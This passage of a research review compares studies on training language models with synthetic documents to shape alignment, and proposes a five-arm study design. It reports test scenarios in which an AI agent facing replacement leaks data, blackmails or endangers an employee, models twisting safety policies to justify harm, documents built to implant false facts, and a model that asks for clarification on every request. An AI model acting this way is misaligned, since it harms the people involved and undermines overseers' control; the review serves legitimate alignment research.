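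The lack of replayed text is harder to assess. Tice and colleagues and Baines and colleagues both mixed replayed text with their documents in equal amounts. Without it, a model may adapt more strongly to the documents' style and then lose more of the effect in later training. OpenAI's capability tests found no lasting damage, but they can't rule this out. A repeat in which replayed text made up half the training text would settle this, but surprisingly, no such run accompanied the original three.

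#### Later training that builds on the documents

Documents might do more to shape what a model learns afterwards than to change its behaviour on their own. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning then adopted different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. The method also substantially reduced misconduct in agentic tests. In OpenAI's experiment, the later training consisted of maths, code and reasoning problems and deliberately left out lessons about conduct, so the documents had little to shape. Its results may therefore underestimate the same documents' effect in normal training, which would include such lessons.

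This kind of effect can extend to free-form replies. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents and an equal amount of replayed text. The documents described AIs that behave unsafely in a special quarantine mode and behave normally otherwise. After general chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful advice under a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, then tested it without that prompt.

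The documents limited how far the bad advice spread. A model trained on documents covering several kinds of unsafe behaviour had an average misalignment rate of 17% over six tests unlike the fine-tuning, compared with 41% for a model with the same system prompts but no such documents. One of the six tests is an open-ended version of the 4,174 questions by Tice and colleagues. It is especially useful here because it changes the answer format but keeps the subject, whereas OpenAI's chat tests changed both. But the 17% and 41% are averages over all six tests, so they don't isolate the effect of the format.

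Even this result depended on the set-up. It did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. The documents typically included a user's question and an AI's reply, so they were closer to a chat test than most articles would be. Prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the misconduct even without the quarantine marker. O'Brien and colleagues did as well or better without special documents by fine-tuning with a system prompt that openly described the advice as harmful.

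## Experiments that vary the kind of training text

A researcher can also hold the test fixed and change the training text. If documents that look less like the test work equally well, the resemblance contributed little. If they work worse, the resemblance may have inflated the original result, or the new documents may have taught the model less. Four studies from 2026 varied the training text this way, but each changed several features at once, so it is hard to tell which feature mattered.

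### Scenario documents and fiction

Tice and colleagues compared their scenario documents with two collections of fiction in which an AI's good behaviour is part of a larger plot. The first has 5,219 public-domain texts (881 million tokens) with a friendly AI written in. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gets a happy and steadfast AI companion. The second has 28,872 stories (346 million tokens), set in many countries and periods, about a virtuous entity whose name is a placeholder token instead of "AI". The entity follows a list of constitutional principles.

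Tice and colleagues added each collection during midtraining, using the corpus from which they had filtered most writing about AI. Scenario documents cut misaligned choices from 30.9% to 2.3% on the Articles questions and from 21.7% to 0.8% on the Textbook questions. Both fiction collections did far worse, and the researchers report them as a negative result.

Fiction removes nearly every overlap in the three-term model. The stories don't retell test questions, so *m* should be close to zero. A novel about a boy and his AI companion on a raft also doesn't set out two courses of action and explain why the AI chose one, so most of *h* should disappear too. Similarity to the test is therefore a plausible main cause of the difference. But Tice and colleagues name two other possible causes, and the fiction differs from the scenario documents just as much in both.

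One difference is the density of information about the AI. Much of a story is about other characters, scenery and plot, and the AI is often not the main character. The rewritten classics average about 169,000 tokens each, compared with roughly 1,500 for a scenario document. The models read at most 16,384 tokens at a time during midtraining, so a classic of average length is split into more than ten stretches, and the AI may be missing from some of them.

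However, density would have to be very low to explain the result by itself. If only a tenth of the rewritten fiction concerns the AI's conduct, that is still 88 million tokens, about as many as the scenario documents supplied in the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, and most models reached their final rate early in midtraining.

The other possible cause is that the plots have low stakes. A model can learn from a story about a loyal travelling companion that AIs are kind, without learning whether they would copy their weights to an outside server. Tice and colleagues suspect that inferring the second from the first is too hard for models with 6.9 billion parameters. If they are right, the fiction failed because it left out the subject of the test. A training text is allowed to share its subject with the test, so this cause would not count as inflation.

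The researchers could separate the effect of fictional form from the other differences by training a model only on the science fiction passages and film summaries already in their scenario documents. These texts have the dilemmas and the density, but in fictional form. The researchers could also add a test that resembles the fiction. The two-option questions are close to the scenario documents and far from both story collections, so they can't show whether a model learned something from the stories that would appear in other tasks, such as continuing a story about an AI and a friend.

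The placeholder stories had one positive result. When the prompt identified the model as the entity from the stories, it chose misaligned options less often than the baseline trained on unfiltered text. Tice and colleagues take this as some evidence that a model can form an alignment prior for a persona other than an AI assistant. However, the baseline is a lenient comparison, because filtering alone lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points.

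Fiction can work under other conditions. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with training that included stories about admirable AIs, although they combined the stories with other documents and used a much more capable model.

### Documents and question-answer pairs about animals

In the fiction comparison, the training text most similar to the test worked best. *Alignment midtraining for animals* found the opposite, at least at first. Its test consists of questions to an assistant, yet training on documents led to much better results than training on question-answer pairs.

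Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, wrote the documents from a template that combined 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and 8 kinds of text, such as policy memos and research abstracts. The template included an invented finding that AI assistants with good general training come to care about other species on their own. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account and benefit from, but never told the reader to care about animals. The question-answer pairs had similar content in chat form. In one, a user asks whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer "brutal and inhumane treatment", and the assistant replies that they can be.

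The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a released chat model, on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 prompt-and-answer pairs. The model learned from every token of the documents but only from the assistant's answers in the pairs, and those answers averaged 74 tokens. By the researchers' count, the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the 0.19 million from the pairs.

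They trained with a low-rank LoRA adapter, hoping to force the model to learn general features of the text instead of memorising it. The adapter adds a product *BA* to each weight matrix *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, then *B* is 4,096 by *r* and *A* is *r* by 4,096, where *r* is the rank. At the rank of 32 used here, the adapter has 262,144 adjustable numbers for a matrix with 16.8 million. Across all the layers of this model, it has about 84 million, while the training set has at most 5 million tokens. The adapter therefore had ample capacity to memorise the text, so its low rank is weak evidence that the model learned something general.

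The main test, ANIMA, has 26 open-ended questions. In one, a farmer asks about timing, equipment and rules for spraying 1,200 acres of corn against aphids, and a good answer also brings up harm to animals. A language model grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 dimensions are relevant. The researchers ran the test right after the training on text about animals, and again after further training on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals.

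| Stage | Trained on documents | Trained on question-answer pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unrelated training | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The researchers expected the pairs to have some advantage, because they give practice in answering questions and ANIMA consists of questions. Any *h* from the chat layout would have favoured the pairs, but the documents still led by 36 points. So training text that shares the test's layout doesn't always produce the higher score.

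It's less clear that the model trained on documents led because it had become more compassionate. The model trained on pairs gained 11 points from conversations that had nothing to do with animals, and the researchers suspect that the structure of their pairs had limited its earlier score. Its short answers are a likely reason. One ANIMA question, about a newly discovered sea creature, lists five considerations for scoring, and a model that has learned to answer in about 74 tokens will struggle to raise them all, whatever it values. The model trained on documents may have benefited from learning to write like a policy report. Both habits would fade as the models trained on ordinary conversations, which is consistent with the table.

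The documents' effect may also have persisted after the gap disappeared. For another comparison, the researchers used the same pipeline to write documents about urban density for a control model, then trained both models further on 5,000 unrelated question-answer pairs. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the control scored 44.8%. This comparison isolates the content better because both models' documents had the same form, and a gap of 11 points remained after the later training. Both the documents and the pairs may have had a lasting effect of about that size.

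#### Remaining overlaps

The documents had no chat layout, but they shared other features with the test. Its designers chose questions about situations that do not appear in the training data. Yet one printed document credits a park in Singapore with reducing "urban fox displacement by 65%", and one printed question comes from a city that wants to relocate a colony of urban foxes from a park. The document doesn't answer the question, but it associates this situation with concern for the foxes. The researchers also developed the test step by step alongside the training experiments, so the two had more chances to become similar than if the test had been independent.

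Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so a model could also score higher just for having picked up Gemini's phrasing. This may affect the study's comparison of document writers. Training on 1,000 documents by Gemini gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast, using the same template. The researchers suggest that models built for broad instruction-following write better documents of this kind, but Gemini's role as judge could also explain some of the difference, and each score comes from a single training run. Having another model regrade the same answers would show how much of the 8-point lead depends on the judge.

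The leading questions in the pairs don't explain why documents came out ahead. When the researchers had Gemini reword the questions neutrally (asking what conditions yaks live in, for example) and left the answers alone, documents were still ahead by 7 points. Because the test stayed the same, this check can't show whether documents would also be ahead on another kind of test.

On individual dimensions, the model trained on documents did better at being cautious about later effects, prioritizing larger harms, and admitting uncertainty, but slightly worse at mentioning large-scale harm to animals when the user hadn't raised the subject. That last dimension comes closest to measuring a disposition, because nothing in the prompt points to the approved answer.

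The study also varied whether the documents mentioned AI. The researchers wrote 5,400 documents saying that AI systems care about animals, and 5,400 on the same subject with every mention of AI filtered out. A base model became noticeably more compassionate after training on the first set. The two sets had the same subject, author and form, so the link to AI systems probably caused the difference. This fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues.

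Results were mixed on tests less closely related to the documents. Compared with the urban density control, training on animal documents raised scores for compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. Replies in this test often turned into gibberish, so the scores partly depend on how coherent each model was. The documents made no significant difference on tests of power-seeking, corrigibility and resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers acknowledge that the two findings are somewhat inconsistent, though compassion and corrigibility are different subjects and there is no strong reason to expect an increase in one to increase the other.

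### Different documents before the same conversations

Li and colleagues controlled frames most cleanly, by varying the documents while keeping the later conversations identical. Their method, model spec midtraining, trains a model on documents that discuss a written specification of how it should behave, then fine-tunes it on conversations in which an assistant follows the specification.

In the first example, the conversations contain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone who values affordable things, favours American culture or merely likes certain cheeses would have these preferences. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explains the preferences by affordability and another that explains them by attachment to America. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the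 same conversations.

The first model went on to prefer more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. One can describe what happened with Bayes' rule. If *D* is the set of cheese conversations, the odds between the two explanations after fine-tuning are

p(affordability | *D*) / p(America | *D*) = [p(*D* | affordability) / p(*D* | America)] × [p(affordability) / p(America)].

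The conversations fit both explanations about equally well, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The odds after fine-tuning are then about the same as the odds before it, which depend on the documents. (A language model doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but it accounts for the pattern.)

Both models were fine-tuned on the same conversations, so practice with chat or with stating preferences can't explain why they differ. The test also used new items in areas outside the fine-tuning, which removes *m* for the conversations. The documents and the test still deliberately overlap in subject. A document explaining that the model values affordability already implies that it will prefer the cheaper painting. The example is evidence that documents can determine which principle a model takes from demonstrations, an effect that goes beyond a habit of completing one kind of text.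 It doesn't show that the model would still follow the principle when doing so has drawbacks, because its answers in these tests have no consequences.

Models trained on the documents and then on general chat data, without the cheese conversations, showed the intended values less consistently in the new areas. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds, so luck in one training run is unlikely to explain the difference.

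#### Agentic misalignment

In Li and colleagues' second, higher-stakes test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and goal-guarding. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why reasoning from ends to means is unreliable for a model with limited knowledge. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

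They compared this method with fine-tuning alone on conversations in which the assistant reasons in writing before it answers. This fine-tuning follows part of deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned | Qwen3-32B, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

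Adding documents to conversations with reasoning improved the log-odds by about 2.9 for the older model, Qwen2.5, but by only 0.8 for Qwen3. Li and colleagues write that neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the combination. That is clearly true for Qwen2.5 but more arguable for Qwen3, where conversations alone already reached 14%.

Each training conversation was one question and one reply. The test involves tools, a long series of messages and an opportunity the model has to find for itself. That removes the answer format, most of the layout and the two written options, so a habit like the second model's in the sales-forecast example would be of little use.

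The subject of the documents, however, was very close to that of the test. The specification deals with fear of termination, the motive that the email scenario is built to provoke, and documents based on it could easily include AIs that face replacement. Some item overlap is therefore likely, even if no document mentions email. But the documents did not work alone, so recalling such cases was not enough. The result is good evidence that training in two plain formats can change conduct in a third, on a subject that the developer has chosen in advance. It provides little evidence about whether the same models would also cheat less on programming tasks.

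Li and colleagues also tested which kind of specification works best. They wrote three versions with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many detailed subrules and was as long as the version with reasons. All three used the same amount of training text. Adding either reasons or subrules lowered misalignment. They also counted how often a model twisted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

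Reasons and extra rules both helped, and for this one fault reasons helped more. The improvement from extra rules suggests that some of the benefit comes from covering more cases, with or without explanations. Each version of the specification also had its own fine-tuning conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents.

### Documents and conversations for Gemini 3 Flash

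Google DeepMind adapted these methods to a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and directly compared documents with conversations. Its interpretability team started from a list of positive traits and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate situations in which each trait would matter. The team then produced documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, about a Gemini that has the trait, and conversations in which the assistant shows the trait while giving advice on a difficult matter.

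The team picked safety tests that differ from the training conversations in at least one respect.

| Test | What the model faces | Main difference from the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | It acts as therapist to a client, played by another model, whose delusions escalate | Many turns and an adversary who persists |
| ODCV | It could reach an objective by violating a constraint | Tools and pressure to perform |
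| Agentic Misalignment | A goal conflict or a threat to its autonomy, which it discovers at work | Tools and many turns |
| Audit Agents | An auditor tries for five turns to provoke a violation of one trait | Pressure that adapts to each reply |

Training on conversations improved results on every safety test, some mildly and others significantly. Training on documents improved results on most of the tests, and adding documents to conversations often improved them further. Documents did better at first in the animal study, but conversations were more reliable here.

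The quality of the conversations probably accounts for much of this reversal. The answers about animals were short replies to leading questions, whereas Google DeepMind had a strong model criticise and rewrite every answer, filtered out unrealistic ones, and mixed the result with the model's ordinary chat training. Frame overlap may also have helped. All four tests put the model in the position of an assistant, as the conversations did and the documents did not, so what the model learned from the documents had to generalise further. A test that did not put the model in that position, such as having it predict what Gemini does in a news report, would favour the documents in the same way.

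Google DeepMind also spent many weeks working on the documents without positive results, and its early models often lost capabilities. Its results improved after it started from a checkpoint without chat training and planned each document in advance, including the trait, the action that would display it, and how the document would convey the reason for the action. This plan resembles the template used by Tice and colleagues. Google DeepMind did not test these changes separately, so it can't say which of them mattered.

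#### Knowledge, habits and lost abilities

The team also asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the list of traits. Models learned the list much better from documents than from conversations. Early models could already name more of the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. A model's score on a test that asks what an AI should do may therefore improve before its conduct changes. Two-option dilemmas partly share this weakness.

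The training conversations had side effects that did not show up in the safety scores. Filtering out replies that opened with emotional validation lowered the rate of such openings in the trained model from 26% to 20%. Filtering out replies that opened by agreeing or disagreeing with the user lowered the rate of those openings from 52% to 41%. All of these models scored about the same on delusion validation, and much better than a model trained without the synthetic conversations. Models evidently copy the structure of their training texts even when the test score doesn't depend on it.

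The three-term model does not cover one early failure. To teach "appropriate agency", the team wrote conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is unclear. Each conversation was reasonable on its own, but after training on them, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Because the assistant had good reason to ask in every example, the model could predict the text well by always asking. The three-term model would describe this as a large *g*, since the habit appeared everywhere, but the disposition the developers wanted includes not asking when a request is clear. For the same reason, a report on a model trained to admit errors should include cases with no error to admit.

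Tests with tools can mislead in another way. The synthetic conversations contained no tool calls, and some models became worse at using tools. A model that can't operate a tool may invent a reason for not using it, which looks like a refusal to do harm. Because this raises its safety score in a frame far removed from the training text, a researcher could easily mistake the lost ability for *g*.

The tests removed most of the overlap in format, but some overlap in subject remained because the auditor received a trait from the same kind of document that had produced the training data. The team also used the auditing results to improve its method. An auditor that changes its approach is harder to overfit than a fixed list of questions, as Google DeepMind argues, but the audit no longer counts as a held-out test once it has guided the training. The other three tests are therefore better evidence.

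### Why OpenAI found so little

These results seem to conflict with those of OpenAI, which trained models on aligned and misaligned scenario documents and found no consistent difference between the resulting models except on the two-option questions. The amount of training text is unlikely to explain the conflict, since Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents for their agentic tests, about an eighth of the 340 million that OpenAI used. OpenAI lists kinds of training text that it had not tried, including knowledge of a model's specification and demonstrations of aligned behaviour. Model spec midtraining, published two months later, combines those two.

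#### Different tests and different comparisons

Part of the conflict disappears when the studies are compared on the same tests. Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all used scenarios that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, in which an AI agent could harm people to protect itself or its goals. OpenAI used the blackmail scenario, which was the only chat test where its aligned documents gave clearly better results than its misaligned ones. The tests that showed no effect were ones for which Li and colleagues report no results, such as trade-offs in health and law or impossible programming tasks.

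The studies also make different comparisons. OpenAI based its negative conclusion mainly on comparing good documents with bad ones. Li and colleagues and Google DeepMind compared models that had read documents with models that had not, and some of OpenAI's chat results are also positive in that comparison. If merely reading about AI misconduct helps, however the AIs in the documents behave, the benefit would appear in the comparison with models that had read no documents but not in the comparison between good and bad documents. Such a benefit could explain some of the improvement on the email scenarios, but not the cheese example, where both models read documents and the content determined the outcome.

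#### Explained principles

Another possible explanation is that the successful documents taught principles, while the scenario documents taught cases. This has some merit, but the contrast is only partial because every scenario document also had to explain why the AI acted as it did. The scenario documents did not explain how one principle applies across many situations or what to do when principles conflict. Google DeepMind suspects that a document with such explanations made a difference to its own results, but did not run a comparison to test this.

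The experiments that compared kinds of text give only moderate support. Li and colleagues found that detailed subrules also improved results, so explanation is not the only kind of text that helps. In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, replacing worked decisions with general descriptions made the documents less effective. The specification about self-preservation contained many explained principles, but the documents about it had much less effect when no demonstrations followed.

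#### Demonstrations after the documents

Given that last result, later demonstrations are the best candidate explanation for the difference in size. In both experiments by Li and colleagues, the documents had their full effect only after the model was also trained on conversations in which the assistant acted on them. OpenAI left such conversations out, so its models may have been in much the same state as the early Gemini models, which could name the traits but did not reliably show them.

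Demonstrations aren't strictly necessary. Documents alone improved results on most of Google DeepMind's safety tests, and the animal documents raised ANIMA scores before any later training on conversations. In the animal study, however, the model had already finished its chat training, and the test covered the same subject as the documents. Neither was true of most of OpenAI's tests.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the documents still helped as fine-tuning data grew, increasing the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed. With few conversations, the documents helped a great deal. On Qwen3, adding them had the same effect as using about ten times as many conversations with written reasoning. With 80,000 such conversations, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, and showed almost no misaligned behaviour in either case. Li and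 colleagues concede that their method might add little when reasoning training is extensive, which is the condition that OpenAI set out to imitate. But this part of the work used a single training run, and there was almost no misaligned behaviour left to measure, so a remaining benefit of the documents could have gone unnoticed.

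## Designing a study that separates imitation of a frame from a general shift

Each experiment so far left out a comparison that would have settled a question. OpenAI did not train a model on documents about a neutral subject, Tice and colleagues held out scenarios but not frames, and the studies that varied the training text changed several features at once. A small team can make the missing comparisons with a released base model.

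Suppose the team wants to know whether training a model on documents about AIs that admit their mistakes makes it more honest. One of the team's test scenarios involves a forecast that counts March twice.

### Five versions of one checkpoint

The team trains the same base model in five ways, called arms, with the same settings and number of tokens. In every arm, half of the text is replayed from pretraining.

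| Arm | The other half of the text | What the arm controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Documents in which AIs report their own errors and explain why | (The effect under study) |
| Opposite | The same situations, but the AIs keep quiet | A rise that follows any document about AI errors, whatever the AI does |
| Topic | Documents about errors in AI work in which no AI decides anything | Reading about the subject |
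| Format practice | Lettered questions on geography, biology and so on | Familiarity with the answer format |
| Replay only | More replayed text | Further training of any kind |

The main measure is the trait arm's score minus the topic arm's. In the three-term model, this difference contains *g* (the general part), *h* (the part tied to the frame), *m* (the part tied to the scenarios) and little else. The opposite arm can't separate *g* from *h*, because a model that only copies the choices in its documents will follow whichever set it was trained on. Separating them requires tests in new frames.

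The topic documents are the hardest to write, because even a description of good conduct teaches the trait. Baines and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on documents about their shipping charter and then on ambiguous example assignments. Documents with worked decisions raised the share of choices that followed the charter from 22% to 65%. Documents that only described charter-following AIs still raised it to 37%. A topic document should therefore not say how the AI behaves. An article on how auditors find double-counted months would meet this requirement.

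The same pipeline should generate all three sets of documents. O'Brien and colleagues crossed a pool of a few hundred behaviours with about a hundred forms, such as podcast transcripts. Their three unsafe topics shared one background description and differed only in the pool of behaviours. The sets should also make their points equally directly. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which tested ways of implanting false facts, found that consistency and direct statement affected learning much more than the documents' realism did.

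#### Unusable answers

The format arm and the replay arm guard against a mistake that is easy to make with small models. Before any example assignments, the Gemma 3 12B model with charter documents chose the charter's crew 38% of the time, and the model with only replayed text did so 7% of the time. That looks like a shift of 31 points. But 79% of the second model's answers were unparseable, compared with 6% of the first model's. Among the answers that named either the charter's crew or the cheapest one, the charter's share was 69% with the charter documents and 70% without them. The documents had taught the model to give a usable answer and had not measurably changed its preference at that stage. (Documents about profit-seeking dispatchers did change it, to 39%.)

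The team should report the share of unusable answers in each arm and compare preferences among the usable ones. It could also mix neutral format practice into every arm, which is the correction used for capability benchmarks, but putting that practice in a separate arm lets the team measure its effect.

#### Size and cost

Baines and colleagues report that Gemma 3 4B did not respond to up to 50 million tokens of charter documents, while the 12B model responded clearly to 50 million. A team that wants an interpretable result should probably start with a model of about 12B parameters.

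If we scale the costs that Tice and colleagues report, one pass over 100 million tokens would take six or seven GPU hours for a 12-billion-parameter model. Five arms with three random seeds each would take about 95 hours and cost less than $200, and writing 150 million tokens of documents would add about $75. The actual cost may be several times higher because small runs use hardware less efficiently, but the extra seeds would still be affordable.

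Baines and colleagues recommend a trial run on a released chat model to see whether the documents can teach the trait at all. They skipped this step at first and lost working time and GPU hours.

### Frames that the document writers never see

The team then writes each scenario in at least four frame families. The table lists five, ordered by how much the prompt shares with the trait documents.

| Frame family | The forecast scenario in this frame | What the prompt shares with the documents |
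|---|---|---|
| Two-option question | Report the error or leave it, with lettered answers | An AI, a stated dilemma and both actions |
| One-sentence answer | The same dilemma, followed by "What does the AI do next?" | An AI and a stated dilemma |
| Story | A narrative that stops when the AI notices March | An AI and third-person narration |
| Chat | A user asks for slides based on the forecast | The subject |
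| Tool task | The AI updates a spreadsheet, finds the duplicate and can email the client | The subject |

Whoever writes the documents, person or model, should see only the two-option questions. The other test families stay in a separate file until the documents are final. If the team revises the documents after seeing the chat results, chat is no longer held out, so it is sensible to keep one family unseen until the end.

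A second language model should rewrite the scenarios for the held-out families, with new settings and a different register, because register can affect scores. *Believe It or Not* reports that scores fell on some tests when lay language replaced technical language in its documents, especially on a test that confronts the model with highly technical text. Both versions of the documents conveyed the same belief.

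Rewriting can introduce faults that distort the measurement. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to turn ordinary user requests into benchmark-style questions, but some of the rewrites already included an answer. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that a classifier took for test questions from 55–70% to about 94%.

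Baines and colleagues list further faults that they ran into themselves, and each has a counterpart in a study of honesty:

- **Uneven starting points.** They adjusted the crews' prices until the control model chose about evenly between the two motives. An honesty test needs scenarios that the untrained checkpoint answers both ways, or there is no room for a shift.
- **Motives that coincide.** In their first version, the charter sometimes left several crews eligible, and the models then took the cheapest. If the honest option is always also the one that defers to a human, the score can't distinguish honesty from deference.
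- **Success by another route.** In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, models solved more problems without using the rules that the researchers were testing. An AI that silently corrects March produces accurate slides, but it has not told the client anything.

### Searching the documents for paraphrases

Before training, the team should check which test scenarios already have a close relative among the documents. A search for shared word sequences won't find them. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to retrieve candidates and a language model to judge them, and the same procedure suits a corpus of synthetic documents:

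1. Compute an embedding for every test scenario and for every passage in the documents.
2. For each scenario, retrieve the 100 passages with the highest similarity.
3. Have a model judge each pair against a written definition.
4. Label a sample of pairs by hand and measure how often the judge is wrong.

For honesty scenarios, a suitable definition of a match is a passage that tells the reader enough to answer the test question. The judge should read the scenario without its frame, so that a story about a double-counted month still counts as a match for a multiple-choice question.

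Checking only the closest match misses many duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, while the top 100 matches included a duplicate for 75.9%. Similarity alone can't replace the judge either, because even above a similarity of 0.8, only 60 to 85% of the pairs were duplicates.

They checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 190 hand-labelled pairs. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs. These error rates matter most when duplicates are rare. If a judge finds 70% of true duplicates, wrongly accepts 5.5% of other pairs, and flags 10% of all pairs, the estimated share of true duplicates is (0.10 − 0.055) / (0.70 − 0.055), or about 7%. More than half of the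 flagged pairs are then false alarms.

Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took Spiesberger and colleagues about two days on eight H100 GPUs. The 150 million tokens in this design come to roughly 0.6 gigabytes, which would take about an hour on one GPU. A team that also wants to search the base model's original pretraining data needs other tools. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search over trillion-token corpora that tolerates changes in wording, and it lists 36 benchmark problems that only this search flagged. Manual checks confirmed semantic contamination in some of them.

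The search finds item overlap but can't measure frame overlap.

### Post-training and a positive control

Every arm then goes through the same short post-training. Baines and colleagues used 100 million tokens of general conversations, a tenth of the full Olmo 3 recipe, and this was enough to produce assistant-like behaviour. Post-training roughly doubles the computation the design needs. The team should first remove any lettered questions from the conversations, unlike Tice and colleagues, who left them in.

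After post-training, the team repeats all the tests. It should give the post-trained models the two-option questions both as plain text and as a user's message, to separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the new format.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to add the weight change from the document training to the developer's own chat model, a method Baines and colleagues call grafting. It worked well for them as a proxy in early experiments. However, a graft combines two separate trainings, so it can't show whether a shift survives post-training done after the document training.

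Each frame also needs a positive control, meaning a model that certainly has the trait, so that the team can tell a missing shift from an insensitive test. The simplest control is a copy of the replay arm fine-tuned on demonstrations of AIs reporting errors, in the frame under test but with other scenarios. (The harmfully fine-tuned models of Tice and colleagues served a similar purpose for their questions.)

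The control should have a strong and a weak version, as the results for Gemma 3 4B show. Each figure is the share of choices that followed the charter, and the figures for the document arms are at 50 million tokens.

| Model and documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour the charter | All examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, replay only | 9% | 11% | 96% |
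| Gemma 3 4B, charter documents | 12% | 26% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B, replay only | 22% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B, charter documents | 65% | 88% | 98% |

With full demonstrations, the 4B model follows the charter almost perfectly, so it can evidently do the task. With only 164 examples out of 8,192, its replay-only version hardly changes, while the 12B version gains 43 points. A modest effect of the documents could therefore go unnoticed in the smaller model. The 26% in the second row may reflect such an effect, since the same 164 examples made more difference after charter documents than after replayed text, but it comes from a single run. The first column alone would not have shown this difference.

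### What five shifts can show

Suppose the trait arm beats the topic arm by 30 points on two-option questions, 12 on one-sentence answers, 4 in stories and 2 in chat, but trails it by 3 on tool tasks. The average shift across the five formats is 9 points. How sure can the team be that the true average is above zero?

If each family has 400 questions, the team could pool all 2,000 and calculate a 95% interval of about 6 to 12 points. This interval answers the wrong question. It describes how the average would vary with new questions in the same five families, whereas a claim about a general shift concerns families that nobody has tried. For that, the five shifts are the data:

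interval = mean ± *t* × *s* / √*k*,

where *k* is the number of families, *s* is the standard deviation of their shifts, and *t* comes from the *t*-distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. Here *k* is 5, *s* is 12.9 and *t* is 2.78, so the interval is 9 ± 16, or about −7 to 25. More questions won't shrink it much, because they only make five different numbers more exact. With the same spread, ten families would give a margin of about 9 points and twenty a margin of about 6.

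The same confusion can occur with individual questions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a standard error of roughly 0.3 points from running its 26 questions 30 times each. That figure covers only the variation from rerunning the same questions, so the score on 26 other questions about animals could differ by much more.

The five families are not a random sample of all the frames one might care about, though even the wider interval assumes they are. The average depends heavily on which families the team included. Adding three more kinds of lettered question, each with a shift of 30, would raise the average from 9 to 17 without any change in the model.

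It is therefore better to report shifts by distance from the training text, in an order that the team fixed before testing:

| Distance from the documents | Families | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frame known to the writers | Two-option question | 30 |
| Near | One-sentence answer | 12 |
| Far | Story, chat, tool task | 1 on average (4, 2 and −3) |

For the three far families, the interval is about −8 to 10. Although wide, it rules out the 30 points being a general shift and is compatible with a general shift of up to 10 points. The average of 9 points doesn't show either of these results.

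Each shift should be an average over several training runs, with the spread between runs reported beside it. When rates are close to 0 or 100%, it is safer to measure the shift in log-odds, calculated for each question, than in percentage points.

### Traces in the model's activations

Another check is to compare the model's activations, the numbers it computes for every token at every layer as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of models before and after training on a narrow subject.

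Researchers ran a model from before and after training on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations over the first five tokens. They translated that average difference into the words it most resembles, and also added it to the trained model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. When asked for something like a joke about a barista and a physicist with the difference added, a model trained on documents with false facts about baking cakes began to produce baking manuals.

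The study covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents. An investigating agent based on GPT-5 that received these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to the activations did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Since every document has the same subject, the model can predict the documents better by always giving that subject a higher probability. When the researchers replaced this component of the activations with its values from before training, the models got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text.

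Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces. One web text for every ten documents made a large difference in models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and two web texts per document brought the steered outputs close to normal. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

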